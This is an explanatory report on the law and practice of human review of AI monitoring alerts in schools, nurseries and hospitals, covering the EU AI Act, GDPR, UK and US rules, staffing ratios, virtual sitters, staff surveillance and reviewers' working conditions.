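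The rule for facial recognition is stricter. If a system identifies people at a distance, the deployer can't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A school whose gate camera recognised a banned adult would need two trained people available to check the match before it could act.

### Which monitoring systems are high-risk?

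A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or because its purpose appears in a list called Annex III. Three of the list's four education entries concern admissions, marking and deciding what level of education someone should receive. The fourth covers "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests", as quoted by Media and Learning (2026).

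| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects cheating in exams | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Gate camera that recognises faces | Yes | Annex III lists remote biometric identification |
| Nursery software that evaluates staff | Probably | Annex III lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers |
| Bedroom camera that measures a patient's pulse | Probably | It is likely to be a medical device that needs an outside assessment |
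| Nursery camera that detects falls | Probably not | No entry covers it |
| Software that scans pupils' messages for self-harm | Probably not | The entry on monitoring students covers only tests |
| Camera that detects guns | Probably not | It recognises objects, not people |

The Act therefore regulates software that watches a 15-year-old for cheating more heavily than software that watches her for suicidal thoughts, although a mistake by the second could bring the police to her home. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page says the education entries are there because these systems may determine the course of a person's education and career. That is a good reason to regulate exam software, but it doesn't address the immediate harm that a false alarm about a gun can do.

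Classification depends on the intended purpose, so a small change to a product can affect it. If the vendor of a fall-detecting nursery camera added a feature that ranked staff by how quickly they responded, the system would probably become high-risk. A listed system can still be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people (use their data to evaluate them). Exam software that judges a student's behaviour would be unlikely to qualify for this exemption.

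### The ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school can't use software to infer boredom from pupils' faces or anger from a teacher's voice. It can still use software that labels an email as despairing, because the words of an email are not biometric data.

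The exception doesn't cover systems for detecting depression or burnout at school or work, which the Commission said in its February 2025 guidelines would remain banned. A vendor therefore couldn't avoid the ban by describing a classroom camera as a mental health tool. The guidelines set no minimum age for pupils, so the ban probably covers nurseries that belong to a country's education system.

The ban on inferring people's emotions at work or school doesn't cover physical states such as pain and tiredness. A care home could therefore use a camera that looks for signs of pain in a resident's face, and the ban wouldn't apply to the resident anyway, who is neither at work nor at school. But the nurse in the same picture is at work, so the care home isn't allowed to use the software to infer her mood.

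### When the duties apply

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made it law. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The rules for exam monitoring and the other uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The delay doesn't affect the ban on inferring emotions, which was already in force.

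The Act as adopted in 2024 applied the high-risk duties to systems already on the market only if their design later changed significantly. Systems meant for public authorities had until August 2030 to comply. A private college that buys exam software before the deadline might therefore use it for years without these protections.

The UK is outside the EU, so the Act doesn't bind an English school or hospital. A British vendor that sells in the EU has to comply there.

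### Decisions made without a person

Data protection law already applies to nearly all of these systems. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The regulation's preamble adds that such decisions should not concern children, though the preamble isn't binding.

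A school can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding someone who approves everything. EU data protection authorities said in guidelines from 2018 that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who confirms 400 alerts in an hour spends an average of nine seconds on each, and would struggle to show that she had considered any data beyond the alert.

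The EU's highest court extended this protection in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, a risk score for a pupil might count as an automated decision if the school nearly always follows the score.

#### The UK's 2025 Act

The UK has loosened its version of these rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. An organisation can now make significant decisions without a person involved in more situations, but it must tell the people affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and give them a way to get a human to intervene.

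The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Judging whether involvement is meaningful must include considering how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can add further detail by regulation. The definition puts into law roughly what regulators had already said, but the consequences of not meeting it are now milder. The EU usually requires a person to be involved before the decision takes effect, while the UK may allow a person to review it afterwards. Later review may be acceptable for a refused loan, which a bank can still grant, but it does much less for a child whom the police have already questioned.

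The UK kept stricter limits on fully automated decisions based on sensitive data, including health data. These decisions need explicit consent, or they must serve a substantial public interest and be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A message about suicide will usually reveal something about the writer's health, but a threat to bring a gun to school usually won't. UK law may therefore allow more automation in handling the gun threat, even though that alert is more likely to bring armed police.

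#### Assessing the risks first

EU and UK law require an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The organisation must describe the system, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator before going ahead. Two of the regulators' warning signs are normally enough to require an assessment, and software that scans children's messages for self-harm has three of them: systematic monitoring, sensitive data and vulnerable people.

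English guidance is inconsistent on whether schools with technical monitoring must conduct an assessment. The Department for Education's *Filtering and monitoring* standard says they "will need to", while the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* (2026) says only that they "should consider" one. A school would be wise to follow the department's standard.

Regulators have enforced this duty against schools. In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor (just under €20,000) after a school tested facial recognition on 22 pupils to record attendance. The failings included an inadequate impact assessment. In 2024, the UK's regulator reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex for using facial recognition to take canteen payments without first completing an assessment. Both penalties were small, but neither regulator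 had to wait for the software to harm a child before acting.

### Who is in charge in an English school?

Guidance for English schools is more specific about staff roles than the AI Act is. The Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026* (2026), in force since 1 September, says that every school and college should have a designated safeguarding lead, who advises colleagues about children at risk and works with outside services. A teacher who is worried about a pupil tells the lead, who decides whether to refer the child to social care and whether to call the police.

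The safeguarding lead should always be available, but if she isn't, staff should act without delay and consider speaking to a senior leader or taking advice from social care. Staff should also record every concern, discussion and decision in writing, with the reasons. These records would help a parent who later wanted to know why a joke had led to a visit from a social worker.

The department's filtering and monitoring standard applies the same approach to software:

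| Person | Main duties |
|---|---|
| A named governor | Makes sure, with the senior leader, that the school meets the standard |
| A named senior leader | Buys the systems, documents decisions about what to block, reviews how well the systems work |
| Safeguarding lead | Checks reports, responds to safeguarding concerns, assures governors that the systems work |
| IT support | Maintains the systems, provides reports, carries out technical checks |

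The school should get monitoring reports at least weekly, and immediately when an incident is high-risk. It should record what staff did about each incident and what happened as a result. Users should know that the school is monitoring them, for example through a message each time they log in.

These arrangements would make it much easier to find out who was responsible for an alert than it was at the Essex hospital where Morgan-Rose Hart died. But the checking is not very independent, because the safeguarding lead both handles the alerts and reassures the governors about the system, and the senior leader who bought the software reviews whether it works. The governor may be the only person in the table who has no part in running the system, and is probably a volunteer with little technical knowledge.

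The 2026 edition says more clearly that the review should happen at least once every academic year. The named senior leader should carry it out, with support from the safeguarding lead and IT staff. SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), an article by an online safety charity, says this means a technical team or an outside provider can no longer be solely responsible.

The guidance uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for advice that schools should follow unless they have good reason not to. The wording SWGfL quotes on reviews uses "should", so SWGfL and the law firm Browne Jacobson, in *KCSiE 2026* (2026), overstate slightly when they call the annual review a requirement. Schools do have a legal duty to take the guidance into account, so a school that skipped its review would need a good reason.

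The UK Safer Internet Centre asks more practical questions about the people who read alerts. It says systems that send alerts to the school work best where the school has enough staff, with the right safeguarding expertise, to deal with the volume. Where an outside company manages or supports the system, the school should find out how far the company relies on automation and how well its team understands safeguarding. The school should also know how to report false alarms and missed events to the company. These questions don't set an acceptable error rate, but a school that asked them would learn much more than it could from Gaggle's 3%.

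Most nurseries run by private companies and charities don't have to follow this guidance (Birch, 2026, *Early Years and Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026*). They follow a separate early years framework, which also requires each nursery to have someone who leads on safeguarding.

### What American law requires

The main federal law on monitoring pupils online, the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000, is much less specific. It applies to schools and libraries that receive certain federal discounts on internet access. They must block obscene images and other visual material that is harmful to minors. Schools must also have a policy that includes monitoring what minors do online.

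Such a policy could include having a teacher walk around the room and look at screens. The Act expressly does not require schools to track the internet use of identifiable pupils, so it doesn't oblige them to buy software that scans messages at night. It also doesn't require anyone to review an alert before the school acts on it.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) limits what schools can disclose from pupils' records. In an emergency, a school can share information with the police without a parent's consent if it determines there is an "articulable and significant threat" to someone's health or safety. It must then record what the threat was and whom it told. This is the closest that federal law comes to requiring a human judgement before a school contacts the police about a message. The requirement is hard to enforce, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that pupils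 can't sue under FERPA. The Department of Education can withhold funding, but that would hurt the school's other pupils too.

State laws vary widely, and the recent ones mostly approach human review from other directions:

- Nevada passed a law in 2025 that bars public schools from using AI to perform the mental health duties of counsellors, psychologists and social workers.
- Illinois passed a law the same year that bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own. It covers therapy, so it could affect a school chatbot more than software that scans email.
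- Ohio required every public school district to adopt a policy on AI by July 2026, but left much of the content to the districts.

An earlier Ohio law, as passed in 2024, dealt more directly with monitoring by restricting how schools could monitor the devices they issue to pupils. If a school accessed a device because of a threat to someone's safety, it generally had to tell the parents within 72 hours. A parent who learns of a false alarm in that time can still correct the school's record, but the police may already have visited.

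Florida requires schools to have threat management teams that include people with expertise in counselling, teaching, school management and law enforcement. Such a team would be well placed to judge a message if it saw the message before the police did. Tennessee's duty to report threats of mass violence immediately leaves little time for such a review.

### If the software emails the police

Suppose a school sets its monitoring software to email the local police whenever a message scores above a threshold. At 11 p.m. on a Saturday, a 15-year-old types something alarming on her school laptop. The software sends her name and words to the police, and nobody at the school sees the message until Monday.

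| Law | Does it stop the email? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not |
| EU data protection law | Probably |
| UK data protection law | Probably for a message about suicide, less clearly for a threat |
| English safeguarding guidance | It calls for a person to decide, but schools can depart from it for good reason |
| Children's Internet Protection Act (US) | No |
| FERPA (US) | Perhaps, but the pupil can't sue under it |
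| Tennessee's law on reporting threats | No, and it may encourage the practice |

The AI Act's human oversight rules probably don't cover message-scanning software, because they apply only to high-risk systems. The software might count as high-risk if a vendor sold it for dispatching the police or setting their priorities, since Annex III includes such systems for the emergency services. Even then, Article 14 would require that people be able to intervene, but not that someone approve each email.

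Under data protection law, the case depends on whether sending the email is a decision with a significant effect. The school could argue that the software only passes on information, and that a police officer decides what to do with it. The pupil could reply that nobody chose to disclose her private words, and that a late-night police visit is serious for a child. The pupil's argument seems stronger, particularly if officers visit every time an email arrives. In that case, no one has really exercised judgement, and the SCHUFA ruling suggests that an EU court would look at what happens in practice.

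If the email does count as such a decision, an EU school would need a law that authorised it, or explicit consent. Consent is a poor basis here because a pupil can hardly refuse to use her school's computers. A UK school would face similar limits if the message revealed something about the pupil's health. If the message contained a threat but no health data, the school might comply by telling her about the decision and letting her contest it afterwards. An independent school would have less freedom if it relied on the 2025 Act's new legal ground for safeguarding, which can't be used for solely automated significant decisions.

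The English safeguarding guidance is clearer about what should happen, and leaves the decision about calling the police to the safeguarding lead, or to another suitable person if the lead isn't available. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *When to call the police*, which the guidance links to, covers possible crimes on school premises rather than safeguarding incidents. It recommends that one person at the school ideally handle contact with the police, and that staff weigh the context and record their reasons. It also says that any member of staff who witnesses an emergency should feel able to dial 999, which is sensible because a witness, unlike software that has matched a few words, can describe what is happening.

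If nobody at the school works on Saturday nights, that is a reason to have someone on call, and companies such as Lightspeed already sell that service. The department's *Generative AI product safety standards* similarly call for AI products that pupils use to alert a local supervisor when a pupil tries to access harmful content.

A school with someone on call could still involve the police. The English guidance says that data protection law does not prevent schools from sharing information to keep children safe. A trained person who read the girl's message at 11 p.m. could phone her parents, or call an ambulance at once if she had taken pills. If the message turned out to be a song lyric, the person on call would not need to phone anyone.

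### Do these rules protect children or excuse weak checks?

Some critics of the AI Act doubt human oversight for reasons close to Green's. The 2022 paper *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* found that the draft law put little emphasis on the responsibilities of human overseers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes further and says there is no evidence that human oversight works.

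That last claim is too broad, as the Allegheny call screeners showed, but a narrower version is hard to answer. Even if a vendor provides a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and a college gives a qualified employee the authority to use the button, she might still approve 98% of the false alarms. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits how many she can approve.

Supporters of such rules can reply that a duty gives regulators something to enforce. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that deployers will have to show evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and escalate problems. Companies that break the rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The threat is weaker for state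 schools because each EU country decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

The record so far partly supports both sides. The Swedish and British regulators could act against schools because the law required a specific document and the schools' assessments were inadequate or missing. Maryland's inspector general could likewise point to missing training logs in the Kenwood case. It is much harder to prove that a reviewer had "competence" or that her involvement was "meaningful", so regulators may keep checking documents without assessing the quality of the decisions.

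The duties that produce evidence about those decisions are therefore more useful. If an English school follows its government's standard and records the outcome of each incident, a governor could see that the safeguarding lead had escalated every alert all year, or had dismissed every one, but would still have to ask why.

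## What do staffing and employment rules say about the workers involved?

Neither a camera nor a person watching its footage from another building counts toward the staffing ratio in English and Australian nurseries or American Head Start classrooms. Hospitals have more freedom, and in some, one worker watches a dozen patients by video.

### Who counts in a nursery?

A staffing ratio is the legal minimum number of staff for a given number of children or patients. Head Start is the US government's early education programme for children from low-income families. The Head Start figures below come from *Program Operations*, the rules of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

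| Age | England | Head Start centres | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 1 adult to 3 children | 2 teachers for up to 8 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 2 teachers for up to 8 | 1 to 5 (1 to 4 in Victoria) |
| 3 and 4 | 1 to 8, or 1 to 13 with a suitably qualified teacher | 2 adults for up to 17 (age 3) or 20 (age 4) | 1 to 10 or 11, depending on the state |

England's staff-to-child ratios count staff who are available to work directly with the children. The early years framework (EYFS) separately requires that children usually be within sight and hearing of staff, and always within sight or hearing. A baby monitor wouldn't reduce the number of staff a nursery needs, even if the nursery argued that it kept a sleeping child within hearing. The Department for Education's *Changes to the EYFS framework from 1 September 2026* lists new rules on safer sleep, criminal records checks and banned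 dog breeds, but none on cameras or ratios.

Live monitoring is expensive for a nursery that has only the minimum number of staff. A room with 15 two-year-olds needs three workers. If the manager moves one of them to a desk to watch the building's cameras, the other two can look after only ten children, so the nursery has to hire someone or turn five children away.

Head Start centres must maintain their staff-to-child ratios at all times, with two exceptions. A teaching staff member can leave for up to five minutes, and at nap time another employee or a trained volunteer can replace one teacher. A teacher could therefore go to check an alert from the playground, but not spend ten minutes reviewing the footage.

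In *Active Supervision*, the Office of Head Start advises staff to stand where they can see, hear and quickly reach every child, count the children often, and step in before something goes wrong. In one example, a teacher knows that a girl at the sand table throws toys without looking, so she stands behind her and suggests putting the toy back in the basket. A camera or a remote worker could not step in this way. The guidance also recommends one simple alert, a bell on the door that rings when a child leaves the room.

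Two of the federal rules leave a little more room for technology. Someone who looks after Head Start children in her own home must have "systems to ensure the safety of any child not within view", which might include a camera. A centre can ask HHS to waive the ratios for children aged two and over if it has evidence that its alternative supports their development. It could mention cameras in its request, but even with a waiver, a class of four-year-olds could have no more than 24 children.

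These federal limits may disappear. In August 2026, HHS proposed leaving group sizes and ratios to the states, and said that no provider would have to change arrangements that work for its community. Under the proposal, each state could decide whether a camera justifies having fewer adults in the room. AASA, the association of American school superintendents, calls the proposal the most substantial change to the rules in the programme's 61 years in *HHS Releases Proposed Rule to Rewrite Head Start Standards* (2026). The current rules apply until a final version takes effect, according to *State Of Play* (2026) from the First Five Years Fund, an advocacy group. The group's *The Head Start NPRM* (2026) reports questions about how anyone would monitor compliance with more than 50 sets of standards.

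In Australia, educators count toward the required educator-to-child ratio only if they are physically present and directly engaged with the children, according to Aussie Childcare Network's *New educator to child ratios in early childhood services*. South Australia's regulator, the Education Standards Board, likewise requires them to be working directly with children. The law does allow some remote work outside the ratio. Small centres need access to a qualified early childhood teacher for part of the time, and this can be through communication technology, as Care for Kids' *Childcare ratios and qualifications* explains. The teacher might advise by video on a child's speech, but the educators in the room still have to meet the ratio without her.

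### One worker watching a dozen patients

Few places set staffing ratios for hospitals like those for nurseries. California is an exception and requires at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards, counting only licensed nurses who provide direct care. The ratio doesn't cover sitters, who stay beside confused or unsteady patients to prevent falls.

Some hospitals now use "virtual sitters" instead of bedside sitters. A technician in a central room watches live video of many patients. If a patient starts to climb out of bed, the technician speaks to them through a loudspeaker. If the patient carries on, the technician calls their nurse, and if that fails, sets off an alarm.

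*Watching without walls* (Harerimana and Mchunu, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of these programmes, 21 of them American. Each technician watched between 6 and 15 patients, most often 11 to 15. Most of the 22 studies that measured falls reported fewer falls, and the statistically significant reductions ranged from 25% to 79%. But only two of the 25 studies compared patients with a similar group over the same period, and at least five had financial ties to the vendor.

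The evidence on injuries is weaker. Only four of the ten studies that measured falls that caused injury found a significant reduction. *Implementation of a Continuous Video Monitoring Program to Decrease Inpatient Falls* (Kalafus and colleagues, 2025) reports that falls at one long-stay hospital dropped from 343 to 257 after video monitoring began, but those causing injury dropped only from 29 to 27. The programme may have prevented mostly harmless falls, or there may have been too few injuries to show an effect.

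In several studies, most of the remaining falls happened to patients nobody was watching. One rehabilitation hospital could monitor 15 of its 115 beds, and one emergency department could cover only a fifth to a quarter of its high-risk patients. A low fall rate among monitored patients is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the whole hospital.

Watching 12 patients one-to-one around the clock takes 288 hours of work a day, while staffing one technician's post to watch them all on screen takes 24. The real saving is usually smaller, because many of the patients on screen would never have had their own sitter. Programmes in the review cut sitter hours by 10% to 91%, and in one, the technician shifts offset the sitter shifts saved. A central programme with 12 patients per technician needed the equivalent of 51.6 full-time staff. The evidence that bedside sitters prevent falls is very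 weak, so hospitals may be replacing one unproven method with another that is cheaper.

The review found no agreed number of patients that one person can safely watch. A hospital can assign more patients to each person without buying new equipment, except perhaps a larger screen. *UCHealth's virtual health center*, an account of a large Colorado health system, describes how managers learned over time that each technician could watch more patients.

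UCHealth's *Centralized sitter model supports patient safety* reports more than 169,000 interventions in the 2026 financial year, with an average of 120 patients on the system each day, or about four interventions per patient per day. If each technician watched 12 patients, she would intervene about twice an hour. Although this seems manageable on average, several patients may need her at once, and while she is persuading one man to sit down, she can't give her full attention to the other 11.

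### When AI watches first

Seven of the studies in the review used AI to detect when a patient was getting up or had fallen. In six of them, alerts went straight to staff already on the ward, and no one was assigned to watch the video. This means no one has to watch a screen all night, but nurses have to check the alerts.

One depth-camera system caught more than 97% of the events it was designed to detect. The share of its alerts that were correct was 56% to 59% at first and later rose above 70%. It gave nurses a median warning of about 28 seconds before a patient left the bed unattended. In a different system, the median response time was 21 seconds. If both figures applied to the same ward, a typical nurse would have about seven seconds to spare, and many would arrive too late.

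Without dedicated observers, staff attended only 50.9% of alerts, according to Harerimana and Mchunu. Some of the ignored alerts were presumably false alarms or concerned patients who could walk safely. The studies of fully automated systems did not measure how much work the alerts added for nurses, so they can't show whether the systems relieved staff or gave them another task.

A system that detects falls well may not prevent them. A Korean study, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), examined a cancer ward where cameras sent alerts to the nurses' station. The software had detected 99.7% of falls in a performance test. The researchers matched 3,002 admissions from after the system was introduced with 3,002 from before, and counted 17 falls with the system and 20 without it. After they adjusted for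 differences between the patients, the estimated odds of a fall were 1.48 times as high with the system, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 3.60. These results don't show whether the system helped, made things worse or did nothing.

The software raised an alert when a patient was lying or sitting on the floor, squatting or bending at the waist. Once a patient is on the floor, a nurse can only shorten the wait for help, and the study did not set out to measure that wait. A human sitter might have noticed earlier, when the patient was looking for his slippers. One of the researchers worked for the company that makes the system, which makes the unimpressive result more believable.

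### Relief for short-staffed teams, or a reason to stay short-staffed?

Employers argue that video monitoring frees staff for more useful work. UCHealth says its programme lets nurses concentrate on their main roles and reduces the strain of finding bedside sitters. Bryan Health, a hospital group in Nebraska, moved the equivalent of ten full-time staff out of one-to-one care so that they could look after more patients, according to *How Bryan Health built staff trust, redeployed 10 FTEs from 1-to-1 care*, a page on the website of its vendor, Artisight. An assistant may well do more good helping eight patients than spending every night beside one restless patient.

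Some families may welcome it too. In *Virtual observation brings extra layer of safety for hospital patients*, Kuhlmann (2026) presents a new programme at a hospital in Edmonton, Canada, as a way to give relatives peace of mind. The article is the hospital's own publicity, but a daughter who can't stay with her father all night has good reason to want someone watching him.

Unions worry that if a ward gets through a year with fewer people, its managers may treat the lower number as normal in the next budget, making a temporary shortage permanent. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, has argued that hospitals use AI to replace or deskill nurses when they should be hiring more. Staff opinion is more mixed. In one study in the review, only about 13% of 55 hospital staff thought video was as effective as a bedside sitter, but in another, between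 73% and 100% of those asked believed that video monitoring worked.

The unions' argument is strongest where the hospital cuts the staff who would respond. A technician who sees a patient climbing over a bed rail can only call someone, and help takes longer to arrive when fewer people are on the ward. If a ward stops using two bedside sitters but keeps one of them as an extra assistant, both sides could reasonably be satisfied. If both leave, the nurses have to answer the technician's calls in addition to their other work. A hospital that says it is easing the load on its staff should be able to show how many people were on each ward before and after.

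Staff-to-child ratios set a legal minimum for nurseries, but a nursery that employs more staff than required might cut back after buying cameras. According to the Victorian Government's review, however, adding educators without changing how they supervise children would not necessarily improve safety and could worsen the shortage of workers.

Pay also affects that shortage. In November 2026, the US government published a final rule removing the wage and benefit requirements it set for Head Start in 2024. The First Five Years Fund reports that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and that programmes can still pay more.

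### When the software watches the staff

Cameras that watch children and patients also film the people who look after them. *Oppose the mandatory use of CCTV in Early Childhood Education and Care*, an Australian petition by educators and parents, calls this a breach of trust, privacy and professional integrity. The expert panel for Australia's national assessment of nursery cameras included two unions, the Australian Education Union and the United Workers Union, and a parents' group, The Parenthood, according to the Australian Department of Education's *National CCTV assessment*.

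Many people told the Victorian Government's review that few parents were pushing for cameras. Some staff may want them because footage can clear a wrongly accused worker. A second adult in the room can also clear them, and the review noted that its "four eyes" standard protects staff as well as children.

Some software goes further than recording teachers and scores how well they do their jobs. For *When AI Meets Early Childhood Education*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 370 hours of ordinary interaction between teachers and children in 105 Chinese preschool classrooms, with quality ratings on standard scales. They built a system that recognises the speech and uses a language model to rate it in the same way. It agreed with human experts up to 88% of the time. In a trial across 43 classrooms, it made assessment 18 times as efficient. The researchers propose replacing yearly expert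 audits with monthly AI checks and targeted human oversight.

Monthly ratings could help a teacher who now gets feedback once a year, but they also create more chances for error. If the system disagreed with an expert 12% of the time on a given item, and the errors were independent, a teacher would have a 78% chance of getting at least one score in a year that an expert would disagree with. Averaging the scores would reduce random errors, but it would not help a teacher whose accent the software handles badly, because her scores would be wrong in the same direction every month.

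How a preschool uses the scores matters as much as their accuracy. A coach can play back a low-rated conversation, ask the teacher what was happening, and perhaps learn that a child was ill. But if the preschool ties pay to the score, the teacher has a reason to perform for the microphone, even when a tired two-year-old would rather sit quietly on her lap.

#### Telling and consulting workers

Employers' duties to staff vary by country, and many are older than AI. In New South Wales, an employer generally has to give staff 14 days' written notice before starting camera surveillance, keep the cameras visible and put up signs. The employer can't film staff in toilets or changing rooms. In Germany, an employer whose workplace has an elected works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. A private nursery's works council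 could therefore accept cameras for investigating injuries but refuse software that ranks staff.

British employers must normally tell workers about monitoring. Since 2023, the data protection regulator has also advised employers to seek workers' views before monitoring begins, unless they have a good reason not to. This consultation lets staff object but doesn't give them a veto. Workers' consent, like pupils', is rarely a sound legal basis for monitoring.

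From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. Software that evaluates nursery staff would probably count as high-risk.

### Protection against automated managers

The EU's Platform Work Directive has stronger rules on human oversight than most employment laws, but it covers only people, such as couriers and drivers, who find work through digital labour platforms. It could cover a carer who gets her home visits through an app, but not a nurse employed by a hospital. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

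The directive requires a platform to have enough people to oversee its automated systems, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision. The platform can't dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. At least every two years, it must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, and involve the workers' representatives. Only a person can decide to close a worker's account. Platforms also can't process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations.

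If an app gives a carer fewer visits because its software flags her for leaving clients' homes too early, the EU's Platform Work Directive lets her ask for an explanation and a human review. The platform has two weeks to reply. If the reviewer learns that a client had gone into hospital, he can restore her visits without risking his own job. An employee whose nursery uses similar software to plan the rota has no such right under the directive.

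American rules depend heavily on the state. Federal law doesn't generally require private employers to tell staff about visible cameras, though the National Labor Relations Board decided in 1997 that a unionised employer must bargain before installing hidden ones. Several states have recently addressed automated management or AI in nursing:

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, amendment to the Human Rights Act | Requires employers to tell workers when AI is used in decisions such as discipline or promotion, and bans discriminatory uses | In force since January 2026 |
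| California, privacy regulations | Require larger businesses to tell workers before automating significant decisions about them and, with exceptions, to let them opt out | Finalised in 2025, with compliance due from January 2027 |
| California, "No Robo Bosses" bill (SB 7) | Would have banned employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss someone | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| Oregon, law on nursing titles | Stops AI from calling itself a nurse | Signed in 2025 |
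| California, law on health care titles (AB 489) | Stops AI from implying that it is a licensed health professional | In force since January 2026 |

The two laws on titles protect patients from being misled and protect the standing of the profession. They don't limit how many patients a technician can watch, or protect a nurse who ignores an alert because she is busy with someone sicker. The Illinois law could help a nursery worker whose employer disciplines her over an AI alert, because she would at least know that the software had contributed to the decision. California's privacy regulations apply mainly to for-profit businesses, so they wouldn't cover public schools and many hospitals.

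### The reviewers' own jobs

The people who check alerts for a living are often much less visible than the nurses and teachers who receive them. The most detailed reporting on school monitoring dates from 2022, when The 74, an American education news site, interviewed former reviewers at Gaggle, the company that scans pupils' messages. They described low-paid contract work without benefits such as mental health care, pressure to put speed ahead of quality, and repeated exposure to explicit material. One had reviewed pupils' files on her laptop in the stands while her own child played basketball. Gaggle may have changed its practices since then, so these accounts may not describe the job today.

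A vendor that charges a fixed price per pupil still has a strong financial reason to keep reviews short, because it keeps what it saves on labor. If a district's software flagged 40,000 items in a school year, reviewing them at nine seconds each would take 100 hours and cost $2,000 at $20 an hour. At two minutes each, the work would take more than 1,300 hours and cost nearly $27,000. The school doesn't see the discarded items, so it might never notice that the review had become careless.

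Speed targets also affect which mistakes reviewers make. A reviewer can recognise an obvious song lyric in a moment, but needs much longer to read back through a conversation and work out whether a girl is joking about her mother hitting her. If a company measures only items reviewed per hour, a reviewer who reads the conversation looks slow.

Reviewing flagged material can harm the workers who do it. School reviewers may read suicide notes and see sexual images of children, sometimes many times in a shift. Social media companies faced this problem earlier, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. A school district that buys human review could ask the vendor whether its reviewers get counselling, breaks and the option to blur images. It should also ask whether contractors get the same support as employees, since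 they often aren't covered by sick pay and workplace insurance.

VOLT AI employs reviewers around the world to check alerts about guns in American schools. A reviewer's employment rights also depend on where she works, not where the school is. Even the EU directive covers platform work only if someone does it inside the EU.

Training for virtual sitters is better documented. Harerimana and Mchunu found that programmes ranged from a brief orientation to several weeks, and that some taught technicians about alarm fatigue. Several hospitals retrained technicians after reviewing their performance data.

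Training is of limited use if a reviewer gets into trouble for applying it. She may lose her job for dismissing a real threat, but will probably never hear again about a false alarm she forwards. She can protect herself by forwarding almost everything, but pupils will suffer from the false alarms. A nurse has a similar reason to obey an alert she believes is wrong, particularly if the software records her overrides and her manager counts them as errors.

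Whistleblowing laws only partly protect these workers. In the UK, a nurse who reports that a monitoring system is endangering patients often has legal protection against retaliation. If she dismisses an alert to help another patient and turns out to be wrong, she has made no report, so that protection probably doesn't apply. Her employer would have to protect her instead, for example by agreeing with staff not to discipline anyone for a reasonable override if they recorded their reason for it.

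## How can an oversight arrangement be designed and tested?

Oversight works only if a reviewer can notice a mistake and change what happens next. A school, hospital or care home can check this before anyone is harmed, mainly by sending reviewers test alerts for which it already knows the correct response.

### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions. How fully they must meet each one depends on the setting.

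| Condition | Meaning | How a night nurse might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the outcome | She can reset an alert but has nobody to send to the room |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | A blurred image hides whether the patient is breathing |
| Self-control | She can make a decision and carry it out | She is in the eleventh hour of her shift |
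| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Her manager praises staff who close alerts quickly |

A stop button that doesn't work gives the overseer no causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options". A cancel button is close to a pseudo-option if the police can still act on the alert after the overseer cancels it.

When the EDPS summarised the four conditions, it replaced self-control with the authority to override the system, but a nurse with full authority may still be too exhausted to use it. Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. A deployer therefore can't fairly blame a reviewer if it didn't give her the information she needed.

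An overseer's intentions also depend partly on her employer. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to people who had received welfare payments. The EDPS reports that staff were supposed to check the notices, but managers set targets for the number issued, and many staff sent them out without a proper review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that people are more likely to have the right intentions if the job is motivating and satisfying.

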